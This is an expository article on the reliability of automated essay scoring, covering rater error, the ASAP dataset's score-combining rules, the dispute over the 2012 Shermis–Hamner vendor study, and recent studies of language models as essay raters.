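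Rater error also differs between essays. In the French certification study, pairs of raters gave identical scores 78 percent of the time on essays that all four programs classified correctly, and 63 percent of the time on essays that all four got wrong. The same nine raters scored more than nine-tenths of the essays in both groups, so differences between rater pools probably don't explain the gap. Either some essays are hard for people and programs alike, or the programs were marked wrong because the reference scores for those essays were less reliable. In both cases, a single ceiling for the whole dataset would be too high for the hardest essays and too low for the easy ones. Loukina and colleagues left the question of how PRMSE behaves under such conditions for later work.

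On a short scale, rating error can't be the same size for every essay. On a scale from 0 to 3, an essay can have a true score of 3 only if every rater gives it a 3, so its error is always zero. An essay with a true score of 2.5 may get a 2 from half of the raters and a 3 from the other half, and then every rating is off by half a point. Uto's simulation used eleven score points, and he says he has not yet tested very coarse scales or very lopsided score distributions. ASAP prompts 3 and 4 have four score points, and many prompt 4 essays have a score of zero.

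The number of points on the rating scale also affects measured reliability. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated pairs of raters on scales from 2 to 100 points, holding the rate of exact agreement fixed. Reliability rose steadily up to about seven points and hardly at all after that. ASAP prompts 2 to 6 all use scales with fewer than seven points.

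Rounding averaged ratings lowers measured agreement further, and the ceilings leave this loss out. An average of 3.5 has to become a 3 or a 4 on a whole-number scale, while a sum of 7 can stay as it is. Uto's ceiling is the same for sums and averages because the sum of two ratings is twice their average. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena trained the same kind of program on ASAP prompt 1 both ways. It had a QWK of 0.784 with sums and 0.714 with averages.

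In Uto's ASAP table, the BERT program exceeds the one-rater level on exactly the three prompts whose reference scores are sums. It falls short by 0.03 on prompt 5 and 0.05 on prompt 6. In the experiment by Doewes and colleagues, sums gave a QWK 0.05 to 0.06 higher than averages on those two prompts, so rounding the averages could account for the whole shortfall. On prompts 3 and 4 the program falls short by 0.17 and 0.12, but sums raised QWK by only about 0.03, so there it seems to score less well than a single human rater would.

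## How two ratings become one reference score

ASAP's rule for combining two ratings into a resolved score varies by prompt, and on five of the eight prompts the result is neither the sum nor the average. If two raters give an essay a 2 and a 3, its resolved score is 5 on prompt 1 and 3 on prompt 5. On prompt 2 it is whichever score the first rater gave. The rule determines what a program learns to predict. It also affects how well a program seems to do compared with human raters, which led to a long dispute about the 2012 results.

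### The rule for each prompt

*Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), a reprint of a 2013 article, describes the rules in detail. Les Perelman, a retired director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a persistent critic of machine scoring, drew on the dataset's documentation and, where that was incomplete, on the scores themselves.

| Prompt | Resolved score |
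|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of the two ratings if they are at most one point apart; otherwise a supervisor rereads the essay |
| 2 | The first rater's score; the second rating only serves to check reliability |
| 3, 4 | The higher of the two ratings |
| 5, 6 | The higher of the two ratings, apparently with adjudication if they are more than one point apart |
| 7 | Sum of the two ratings, however far apart they are |
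| 8 | Sum of the two ratings, however far apart, but a third reader adjudicates 17.7 percent of the essays |

Uto describes prompt 2 differently, grouping it with prompts 3 to 6 and saying that the resolved score is either the minimum or the maximum of the two ratings. Both descriptions are technically true, since one rater's score is always either the lower or the higher of a pair. But Perelman's is more exact, and agreement figures from the competition's test essays support it. The second rater matched the resolved score on 76 percent of the prompt 2 essays, the same rate at which the two raters matched each other. If the resolved score were the higher rating, the second rater would have matched it on about 88 percent, because he or she would have given the higher score in about half of the disagreements.

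The test figures also confirm that the higher rating becomes the resolved score on prompts 3 and 4, a rule the documentation leaves out. On prompt 3, the raters' average scores were 1.79 and 1.73, with a midpoint of 1.76, and they disagreed on 28 percent of the essays. If they were always one point apart when they disagreed, using the higher rating instead of the average of the two adds half a point on those essays, or 0.14 overall. That gives 1.76 + 0.14 = 1.90, the actual average of the resolved scores. The same calculation for prompt 4 gives 1.51, which also matches the actual average.

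The resolved score on prompt 2 is a single rating, so it is noisier than an average would be. Uto's ceiling of 0.947 for that prompt implies that a single rating has a reliability of 0.81, which puts the ceiling for the official resolved score at √0.81, or 0.90. A third human rater should agree with that score at about 0.81, the same level at which the first two raters agree with each other.

### The 2012 vendor study

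The Hewlett Foundation based its claim that software had matched trained educators on a study by Mark Shermis, then a dean at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner. *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays*, presented at a conference in April 2012, covered nine commercial scoring engines, from companies such as ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill, and 22,029 essays from six states. The companies received 60 percent of the essays, with their scores, to train their engines. The comparison with human raters used 4,343 test essays, between 304 and 601 for each prompt.

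Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring was "capable of producing scores similar to human scores" and that it did equally well on source-based and traditional writing. The table gives the figures that Perelman and the study's defenders disagreed about. Prompt 2 appears twice because raters gave each essay two scores, one for ideas, organization, style and voice (2A) and one for grammar, spelling and punctuation (2B). Benchmark papers normally use 2A.

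| Prompt | QWK, two raters | QWK, median engine | QWK, range of engines | Exact agreement, two raters | Exact agreement, median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 2B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
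| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The median engine beat human–human agreement on five of the nine scores by QWK, but on only two by exact agreement.

### Perelman's objection

Perelman's main statistical argument has four premises:

1. The study measured the human raters by comparing them with each other, and the engines by comparing them with the resolved score.
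2. On prompts 3 to 6, which have 55 percent of the essays, the resolved score is the higher of the two ratings.
3. The quality of essays varies continuously, but raters must give whole numbers. Two good raters will therefore often differ by a point on an essay that falls between two scores.
4. An engine that trains on resolved scores can learn to round these essays up, while a human rater who scores independently has no reason to.

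An engine could therefore show higher agreement than the human raters without judging any essay better. Perelman compares this to two people applying for a job as a rater. The company tests the first applicant against one existing rater. It tests the second against the higher of two ratings and tells him so beforehand, so he gives the higher score whenever he is unsure, and he gets the job.

Suppose an essay lies exactly between a 3 and a 4, so each rater is equally likely to give either score. The possible pairs of ratings are 3–3, 3–4, 4–3 and 4–4, and the raters agree in two of the four. If the resolved score is the higher rating, it is a 4 in three of the four cases. A program that always gives this essay a 4 would therefore match the resolved score 75 percent of the time, while a third human rater would match it half the time.

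Rounding up also applies to essays that are a little closer to a 3. If each rater has a 40 percent chance of giving a 4, the two raters match 52 percent of the time and the higher rating is a 4 64 percent of the time. A program should round up whenever each rater's chance of giving a 4 is above about 29 percent.

There is good evidence that the engines learned to score higher than the individual raters. On prompt 5 the two raters averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the resolved scores averaged 2.51, and the engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54. All nine engines therefore averaged higher than either rater, as they also did on prompt 3. Shermis and Hamner wrote that the engines' averages on prompt 3 were within 0.10 of the human average, but they used the average of the resolved scores as the human average.

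### Comparing programs and people on equal terms

Perelman considers the comparison unfair on the four prompts that use the higher rating and accepts it on the prompts that use sums, because there the raters' averages match the average of the resolved scores. But any rule for combining two ratings affects the comparison and can favour either side.

If a set of essays were spread evenly between clear 3s and clear 4s, two human raters would match on 67 percent of them. A perfect program, which calculates the right odds for each essay and outputs the likeliest reference score, would match the reference score on 75 percent of the essays if that score is the first rater's, 80 percent if it is the higher rating and 63 percent if it is the sum of the two. The program would therefore match the reference score more often than the raters match each other under the first two rules and less often under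 the third, even though the essays and the odds of each rating stay the same.

Sums always have this effect on exact agreement if the two raters are independent and each score is as likely from one rater as from the other. The raters can match on any score, but a program has to predict one particular total. No total is more likely than a match between the raters, so no program can be expected to beat the human raters on this measure.

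This undermines part of Perelman's case. He counts six scores on which the two raters agreed exactly more often than the best engine matched the reference score. Three of the six are for prompts 1, 7 and 8, where the engines had to predict a sum. On prompt 1, the raters gave whole scores from 1 to 6 and matched 64 percent of the time, while the engines had to choose among eleven totals from 2 to 12. Unweighted kappa, another measure on which he finds the engines well behind, has the same problem because it also counts only exact matches.

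For QWK, a fairer standard is the one-rater level, √(R₁ × R₂), with the human–human QWK in the table as an estimate of R₁. A third rater as good as the other two would have a QWK of 0.78 on prompt 1, 0.78 on prompt 7 and 0.68 on prompt 8. The median engine had 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68. It exceeded human–human agreement on these prompts by 0.05 to 0.07, almost exactly as much as a third human rater would have.

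The higher of two ratings is also less noisy than a single rating, though the gain is smaller than from averaging. If rating errors follow a normal curve, its noise variance is 68 percent of a single rating's, compared with 50 percent for the average. This gives the following estimates, which are only rough because these prompts have four or five score points:

| Prompt | Two raters | Third rater (estimate) | Median engine |
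|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

On prompt 5 the adjustment removes a little under half of the engine's lead of 0.07. On prompt 6 it turns a small lead into a tie, and on prompts 3 and 4 the engines are further behind than they first appeared. The estimates assume that the third rater's scores have the same mean as the resolved scores. A third rater who didn't know the rule would score somewhat lower on average and so have a slightly lower QWK than estimated.

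Taking the higher rating therefore helps engines less on QWK than Perelman suggests. On prompt 5, a third rater would have a QWK of about 0.79 against the average of the two ratings and 0.77 against the higher one. Most of the unfairness comes from comparing human raters with each other on single ratings while comparing programs with a combined rating, which also happens when the reference score is the sum of the two ratings.

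Prompt 2 needs no adjustment because the second rater played no part in the resolved score, so the second rater and the engines were both compared with the first rater's score. On 2A the second rater had a QWK of 0.80 and the engines 0.62 to 0.74. On 2B the second rater had 0.76 and the engines 0.55 to 0.69. Perelman acknowledges one exception, an engine with a higher correlation than the second rater on 2A, but this depends on one of his tables, which gives the second rater's correlation as 0.73. Another of his tables gives 0.80, which would leave no exceptions.

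This is the strongest evidence in his article. Prompt 2 is also an ordinary persuasive essay, so the engines' worse result there doesn't depend on his separate objection that half the prompts test reading rather than writing. But it is only one prompt, and the raters agreed unusually well on it.

### Chance and missing significance tests

The study compared nine engines with the human raters on nine scores, using five measures of agreement, for a total of 405 comparisons. Perelman argues that with so many comparisons, some engine was bound to look good by luck, just as someone who rolls two dice thirty times has a better than even chance of getting a double six. The study included no significance tests to separate luck from skill.

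With test sets of this size, chance typically moves a correlation of about 0.75 up or down by 0.02 or 0.03. If nine engines were equally good, the best result among them would be too high by up to about 0.04. This matters if one quotes the best engine on each prompt, but much less for the median. The 405 comparisons are also far from independent, because all five measures come from the same scores and all nine engines scored the same essays. On prompt 7 the best engine had a QWK of 0.84, 0.06 above the estimate for a third human, so it may really have been better than a single rater there.

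Luck also can't explain why even the best of the nine engines was below the human on prompt 2, because picking the best of nine would make the engines look better than they were.

Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that Perelman's criticisms mostly did not add up, but he conceded that he had not run a regression analysis. He said he had agreed not to run one as a condition for testing the major vendors' software, and that others could analyse the data further. According to Perelman, the original paper did not disclose this condition. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a report on plans to use such software in Australia's national tests, Perelman (2017) says that the team eventually released the raw test scores of seven of the nine engines, but the other two vendors refused.

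Perelman also criticizes the study for not discussing how often engines fell below the usual minimum QWK of 0.70. They did so in 28 of 81 results, compared with one of nine for the human raters. The comparison is unfair for the reason already given, but it shows how much the engines differed. On prompt 7, one engine had a QWK of 0.84 and another had 0.58, and a general statement about what "automated scoring" can do hides that difference.

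### Shermis's reply and later assessments

Shermis replied in 2014 with *The challenges of emulating human behavior in writing assessment*, published in the journal *Assessing Writing*. According to Perelman, Shermis disputed the importance of the objection about the higher rating. The estimates above give him some support, at least for QWK.

It also makes sense to test engines against the resolved score because students receive that score, so a testing program would want an engine to predict it. If a state has decided to give students the benefit of the doubt, an engine that rounds up is following the state's policy. But this doesn't support the claim that engines match or beat human raters, which would require testing the raters against the same score.

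Shermis later narrowed his claim. In a 2014 peer-reviewed article, he wrote that automated scoring seemed able to "consistently replicate the resolved scores of human raters in high-stakes assessment". A review by the Joint Education Oversight Committee (2018), a body of the Ohio legislature, quotes his later advice that the best engines were ready to act as second readers in high-stakes tests and possibly as first readers in low-stakes ones, pending more studies of validity. This proposal is much more modest than replacing human raters. The results on prompts 1, 6, 7 and 8 reasonably support it, but those on prompts 2, 3 and 4 do not, because the median engine there was 0.08 to 0.11 below what another human would have achieved.

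The committee also reported that every engine was inferior to human raters by kappa. That claim is too strong, because on prompt 5 the median engine had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.44 between the two raters.

The most important criticism came from Randy Bennett, who holds a research chair at ETS, the maker of one of the nine engines. According to Perelman's 2017 report, Bennett (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Educational Assessment*, and Bennett and Zhang (2016), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, both found that the human raters in the study were more accurate than the engines. Both also objected to using different formulas for people and machines. Perelman treats their analysis as refuting any claim that the engines matched human reliability. He is right about the engines as a group across all eight prompts, but the median engine did match one human rater on about half of the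 prompts.

Bennett also argues that a program's high agreement with the readers whom testing companies hire for large tests is not evidence that its scores are valid, and that showing validity would require comparing the program with expert readers. Perelman (2016) summarizes this point in *Response to the letter from the Dr. Jack R. Smith*, while arguing against machine scoring in Maryland. No rule for combining ratings can meet this objection, since both ratings come from the same kind of reader.

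Despite these criticisms, the Australian authority responsible for the national tests repeated the original comparison in 2015, writing that every engine in the study had agreed with human markers better than the markers agreed with each other. Perelman's 2017 report checks this claim against the weakest engine, MetaMetrics's Lexile Writing Analyser, which measures the complexity of a text and is not trained on the prompt. It did worse than the two raters on every prompt and nearly every measure. The exceptions were on prompt 8, where its QWK was 0.63 and the raters' was 0.61. A third human would have reached about 0.68 on that prompt, so the engine could exceed the raters' agreement with each other and still do worse than another human.

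### Different targets on the same essays

Since 2012, researchers have used several reference scores for the ASAP essays. Many use the official resolved scores, but others, like Uto, average or sum the two ratings instead. For example, a prompt 5 essay with ratings of 2 and 3 has an official score of 3. Its average is 2.5, which becomes 2 or 3 depending on how the software rounds halves, and its sum is 5.

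These differences are large enough to affect leaderboard rankings. On prompt 1, the gap that Doewes and colleagues found between sums and rounded averages is wider than the gap between many competing programs.

Other projects replace the ASAP scores. *Dataset for Rubric-based Essay Scoring* converts the scores of 1,569 essays from prompt 7 and 723 from prompt 8 to a common set of scores for content, organization and language. It does the same for about 3,600 essays on prompts 1 and 2 from ASAP++, a later version of the dataset with trait scores. A prompt 8 essay once scored out of 60 now has three trait scores and a new total, and a program's QWK on the new total is weak evidence of how well it would predict the old one.

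Sometimes the change is easy to miss. In a copy of ASAP++ on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, a prompt 6 essay about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building has four trait scores of 2 and an overall score of 8, evidently their sum. The official scale for prompt 6 ends at 4. Someone who trained a program on this copy could report a result for "ASAP prompt 6" next to results based on the official scores, even though the two would measure different things.

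A paper should therefore say which reference score it uses, and if it compares a program with human raters, it should measure both against that score. ASAP includes both human ratings, so researchers can also measure the program's agreement with each rater and compare it with the agreement between the two raters. Perelman calls this the standard method.

Each of these targets still reduces two ratings to one number. Gaudeau (2025) argues that this fails to account for genuine variability between examiners. On prompt 7, the raters' scores are added however far apart they are, so an essay rated 6 and 6 and one rated 3 and 9 both have a resolved score of 12. The second essay's raters may have made random errors in opposite directions, or they may have valued different qualities in a story.

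## Disagreement that averaging does not remove

Suppose ten more raters read a prompt 7 story that the first two rated 3 and 9. If the first two were careless, the new ratings will cluster around 6, and the average of all twelve will be a much better guide than the average of the first two. If half of the new raters also give about 3 and the other half about 9, the raters want different things from a story, and more ratings will not remove the disagreement. Raters also depart from the rubric and from one another in systematic ways that the classical model leaves out, and whether averaging helps depends on the cause.

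### Kinds of rater error

Take four letters about computers that deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the six-point rubric, and suppose somebody knows this. The deserved score is the one a correct reading of the rubric gives. It can differ from the true score if raters share a bias. Three invented raters read the letters in order:

| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 | Correlation with deserved score | QWK |
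|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Severe rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rater who avoids extremes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Rater who drifts | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

None of these is random error. Random error occurs when, for example, a tired rater misses a paragraph of letter 3 and gives the letter a 3, but on another day might overlook its misspellings and give it a 5. Averaging more raters' scores reduces random error, as the classical model predicts.

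Severity is a steady tendency to score low. A severe rater who marks every letter still keeps them in order. Severity does more harm when raters divide the letters among themselves, because a severe rater may then give letter 3 the same score of 3 that an accurate rater gives letter 2, even though letter 3 is better. Adding raters helps if the testing program draws them at random from a pool in which severe and lenient raters balance, but not if one trainer has made the whole pool severe.

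The rater who avoids extreme scores shows central tendency. Averaging ten raters with this habit would still give 3, 3, 4 and 4. Stretching the scores afterwards would widen their spread, but letters 1 and 2 would still have the same score.

Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time. The drifting rater gives the last two letters a point more than they earned, yet has the highest QWK of the three. Extra raters help if each reads the letters in a different order, because their periods of generous scoring then fall on different letters. If everyone reads in the same order and tires in the same way, the scores for the late letters stay too high.

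Trait scores are subject to the halo effect, in which a rater's opinion of one trait influences the scores they give for others. Suppose a letter deserves a 6 for organization and a 2 for grammar, but a rater who admires its structure gives it a 6 and a 5. A second rater may well admire the same structure, in which case averaging their scores still leaves the grammar score too high. Giving each trait to a different rater would reduce this error more than adding raters who score every trait.

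Adding raters does not remove a bias they all share, such as the earlier habit of counting words. The average score becomes more reliable but stays just as misleading.

In reasonable disagreement, no rater has made a mistake. One rater gives a story a 5 for its original plot and another gives it a 3 for its clumsy sentences, and each can defend the score from the rubric. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, argues that such cases are unavoidable because a rubric cannot anticipate everything students write, so raters have to reconcile it with their own impression of the text. More raters would show how opinion divides, but an average of 4 would match neither group's judgment. Asking the same raters to score the story again months later would help to distinguish this disagreement from random error, since a settled preference is more likely to recur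 than a careless mistake.

### Separating a rater's severity from an essay's quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, estimates the severity of raters and the quality of essays together. Its simplest form for essays on one task is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives essay i a score of k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the severity of the rater, and τ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.0 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the right-hand side is 0.5, so if the choice lies between a 3 and a 4, the chance of a 4 is 62 percent. For a rater with a severity of 1.0 it is −0.5, and the chance drops to 38 percent. Software works back from the ratings to the values that make them most probable, and in doing so gives credit to essays that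 happened to get a strict rater.

To do this, it needs a record of who gave each rating, and the raters need some essays in common. If rater A's 50 letters average 4 and rater B's 50 different letters average 3, B may be stricter or may have had weaker letters. Twenty letters marked by both would do much to show which explanation is right.

Public datasets often don't record who scored each essay or what marks each rater gave. Uto notes that it is unclear whether ASAP's two raters were a fixed pair or came from a pool. Essay-BR, a collection of Brazilian practice essays, has one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. Some datasets do publish the separate marks, including, according to Gaudeau, ELLIPSE and parts of ASAP++.

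The basic model also assumes that a rater's severity stays constant and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes later versions, some of which allow severity to shift while others let raters differ in consistency. None of these versions can use the ratings alone to detect a bias that every rater shares, because the model measures severity by comparing raters with one another.

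### Programs trained on biased ratings

A program that learns from ratings also learns the raters' habits. If a rater who is a point too strict marks a random half of the training letters, a program that minimizes squared error will score everything about half a point too low. But if the strict rater marks all the letters from one rural school, where many students wrote about farm software, the program may learn that words about farming predict a lower score, and mark down students elsewhere who use them. Cross-validation would not reveal this bias, because the same rater also marked the school's letters in the test part, so learning the bias raises the program's QWK.

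Amorim, Cançado and Veloso studied this problem in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018). Gaudeau cites the paper as part of the evidence that neural programs inherit bias from their training data, which causes systematic errors and lowers performance. Wind and colleagues (2018) also studied rater effects in training sets. Uto and Okano (2021) proposed a remedy that follows from the Rasch approach. They estimate each essay's score with a model that accounts for the raters' characteristics, then train the program on the estimates instead of the raw ratings.

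Averaging does not remove a habit that raters share, and favoring longer essays may be one. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 language models on ASAP 2.0, a set of argumentative essays based on source texts and scored from 1 to 6. In their sample of 1,000 essays, human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length. For the 18 models with openly available weights, the median correlation was 0.42.

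They then used 100 human-scored essays to fit a formula that combined the average score of the three best models with the logarithm of the word count. In one run, the formula gave a 4 to a 610-word essay that all three models had scored 3. It would give a 2 to a 250-word essay with the same model scores. The combined formula had a QWK of 0.758 on the remaining essays, compared with 0.575 for the best single model without fitting. A formula that used only length reached 0.688.

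Rangel and Davalos acknowledge that adding length partly reproduces the raters' behavior, and they advise against using it for decisions that matter to students. A researcher who saw only the rise in QWK could not tell how much of it came from better judgment of writing.

### Five markers and 60 physics scripts

Even when errors are random, five raters may be far too few. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, examined 60 Durham University scripts, each containing five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five experienced markers graded them independently, out of 100 in steps of five. The rank correlation between two markers averaged 0.054, and the reliability of a single marker was 0.035.

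The earlier formula for the average of two ratings extends to any number k:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁).

For five markers this gives a reliability of 0.175/1.14, or 0.15. About 85 percent of the variance in the averaged marks is therefore error, and it would take about 110 markers to reach a reliability of 0.80. The estimate for one marker has a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.11, but even at the top of that interval the average of five has a reliability of only 0.38.

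Two markers of the same script differed by 6.84 marks on average. The human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1 overall, and two marks drawn at random from a normal distribution with that spread would differ by about 6.9. The markers therefore disagreed about as much as they would have if their marks had been shuffled among the scripts. One reason may be that the scripts were similar in quality, since the reliability figure implies that their true scores had a standard deviation of only about one mark, on a scale with steps of five marks.

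Yeadon and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark the same scripts, and averaged the models' marks. Without marking guidance, the models' marks averaged 52.4 against the humans' 66.3, and the combined mark was off by 13.4 marks on average. They then showed the models five example scripts, from weak to strong, with the human marks. The models' average rose to 64.0 and the error fell to 3.16, less than half the difference between two human markers. The rank correlation with the average human mark was 0.034.

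The error can be this small because most of the human marks lie close together. A model that learns from the examples that marks usually fall in the 60s can give every script a mark in that range and never be far off, even if it can't tell which scripts are better. Giving every script the average mark of 66 would produce an error of about 2.3, smaller than the models'. The comparison with the human markers is also uneven, as in the 2012 vendor study, because 3.16 is a distance from the average of five markers and 6.84 is a distance between two individual markers.

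These results do not show that the models are bad judges of physics essays. With a reliability of 0.15, a perfect judge would correlate with the markers' average at only about 0.39, and a sixth marker as good as the other five would correlate at about 0.07. Without guidance, the models' combined mark had a rank correlation of 0.088. Only 55 scripts were left after the researchers removed the examples, so the margin of error is about 0.26 either way, too wide to distinguish the models from another human marker. The same models ranked answers to structured physics questions much as human markers did, with correlations above 0.6.

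### Language models as essay raters

Language models that score essays without training on them are in effect additional raters, and their agreement with people varies widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97. It did not calculate an overall average because the studies used different measures, and some reported only their best result while others reported a range. About half of the studies used GPT-4, so the review provides little evidence about current models.

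Rangel and Davalos tested some newer models. The best open-weight model had a QWK of 0.604 on the 1,000 essays, and the median was 0.481. They also ran four of Anthropic's models on the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, about the same as the published 0.745 for two human raters on this dataset. But with only 50 essays, the interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps those of the best open-weight models on the same essays.

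*Exposía* (2026) reports agreement of 0.78 to 0.90 with human raters for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on academic writing tasks. The measure it uses gives larger disagreements more weight but does not correct for chance, so these figures are not comparable with QWK. A rater who gave all four letters in the earlier table a 4 would score 0.94 on this measure but would have a QWK of 0.

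In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian essays from Essay-BR, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 ASAP essays. On Essay-BR, all 12 models had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity differed far more. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. On ASAP, all 11 models scored below the human average on all four prompts. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study with a similar result, in which models ranked 4,315 ASAP essays much as humans did but gave lower scores.

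Sunkavalli compares the models' spread in severity on ASAP, which is 15 to 33 percent of the score range, with the difference between the two human raters, which is about 1 percent. The human figure probably understates how much individual raters differ. If each of ASAP's two columns of ratings mixes many people, their individual differences would cancel out in the column averages, and nobody can check this without rater identities.

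Averaging does little to correct these errors. Sunkavalli had each model score every essay at least three times, which made its scores steadier but didn't correct its severity. Updating a model can also change its severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. Combining different models didn't help either in Rangel and Davalos's experiment. The median score of the three best open-weight models had a QWK of 0.594, slightly below that of the best one alone. All of the models crowded their scores into the middle of the scale. They gave 97 percent of their scores between 2 and 4, compared with 85 percent for the human raters.

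Severity shows more strongly in trait scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested older open-weight models. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had a QWK of 0.60 on the holistic scores of ASAP 2.0 but only 0.20 on grammar in ELLIPSE, where it scored more than a point too low on a five-point scale. The formula relating QWK to the correlation, means and spreads separates this constant bias from the imperfect correlation. The model's grammar scores correlate with the human ones at about 0.50, and removing the bias would raise its QWK to about 0.49. That is close to the 0.52 between two human raters on this trait, but still short of the 0.60 expected of a third rater.

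In DREsS, a collection of essays by learners of English, the model's content scores were only 0.18 too high on average, yet QWK was 0.39. By the same calculation, removing the bias would raise QWK to just 0.40, because the model and the human raters ranked the essays differently.

Changing the instructions can also change how a model ranks essays. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the rubric on three ASAP prompts, using a rank measure that is unaffected by constant severity. For word choice on prompt 1, GPT-4o's agreement with humans was 0.44 when it scored all traits together, 0.45 when it scored each trait separately, and 0.55 when it also received example essays and context. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding the examples and context lowered agreement from 0.55 to 0.51.

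Huynh and colleagues also found that a model's trait scores and holistic scores ranked the essays more similarly than the two sets of human scores did. They interpret this as a sign that the model applies a consistent standard of essay quality, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. Different people also scored the essays on each rubric, so we should expect the two sets of human scores to agree less.

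### Is the model wrong, or are the ratings?

Li and colleagues point out that low agreement may come from a weak model or poor human ratings. Kucia and colleagues add that a single reference score per essay makes it hard to tell a model's error from legitimate disagreement.

A second independent rating lets researchers measure the noise. In the physics study, the ratings were too noisy to judge any model by. On ASAP 2.0, two raters agree at 0.745. Under the classical model, if the reference combines two such ratings, a scoring model's agreement with it can reach at most about 0.92. So random error can't explain why the median open-weight model reached only 0.48. Either the models or the raters must depart systematically from the rubric.

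Calibration tests how much of the gap between model and human scores is due to severity. Sunkavalli subtracted each model's average bias, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, and the typical error on the Brazilian essays fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained, so the models' scores also differed from the human scores in ways that varied from essay to essay. At a pass mark of 600, correcting one especially severe model cut the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56 to 10 percent, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1 to 16 percent.

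Noise in the ratings can look like a fault in the model. In Rangel and Davalos's data, essays with a human score of 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and those with a 1 got 2.15. Part of this compression is a selection effect, because essays with a 6 include some that the human raters scored too high by chance. Sunkavalli avoided the problem on ASAP by sorting essays by the first rater's score and comparing the models with the second rater, whose errors should be independent. The models still compressed the scale on prompts 1 and 7, but not on prompt 2, and the pattern reversed on prompt 8.

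If noisy ratings are the main problem, models should agree better with human scores on essays where the human raters agree with each other. Huynh and colleagues tested this and found that, for holistic essay scores, the improvement was statistically significant on only one of the three prompts. Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret, because the essays that raters agree on may be easier to score.

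Kucia and colleagues suggest that model scores correlate less with length because the models follow the rubric more closely and avoid a human tendency to confuse length with quality. That is plausible, but the correlation would also be lower if a model failed to notice well-developed arguments. Rangel and Davalos identified 36 essays on which at least two-thirds of the models differed from the human score by two points or more. The models scored 24 of these below the human score, and those had a median length of 674 words, about twice the median for the whole sample. Expert readers could mark these essays again without seeing either score, and if they agreed with the models, the original ratings would be at fault. Researchers could also pad short essays with repeated sentences and give the original and padded versions to different raters. If the padded versions got higher scores, the raters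 would be rewarding length itself.

### Keeping every rating

Gaudeau proposes training programs on the individual ratings instead of one combined score. For an essay that three raters score on a five-point scale, Gaudeau's measure of confidence is

C = (σ²ₘₐₓ − σ²) / σ²ₘₐₓ

where σ² is the variance of the three scores and σ²ₘₐₓ, about 3.6, is the largest it can be on this scale. C is 1 if the raters give 3, 3 and 3, and 0.25 if they give 1, 3 and 5. The proposed program would produce several scores for each essay, each learned from a different rater's marks, and report low confidence when they differ. An examination still has to give the student one grade, but a school could send low-confidence essays to another reader.

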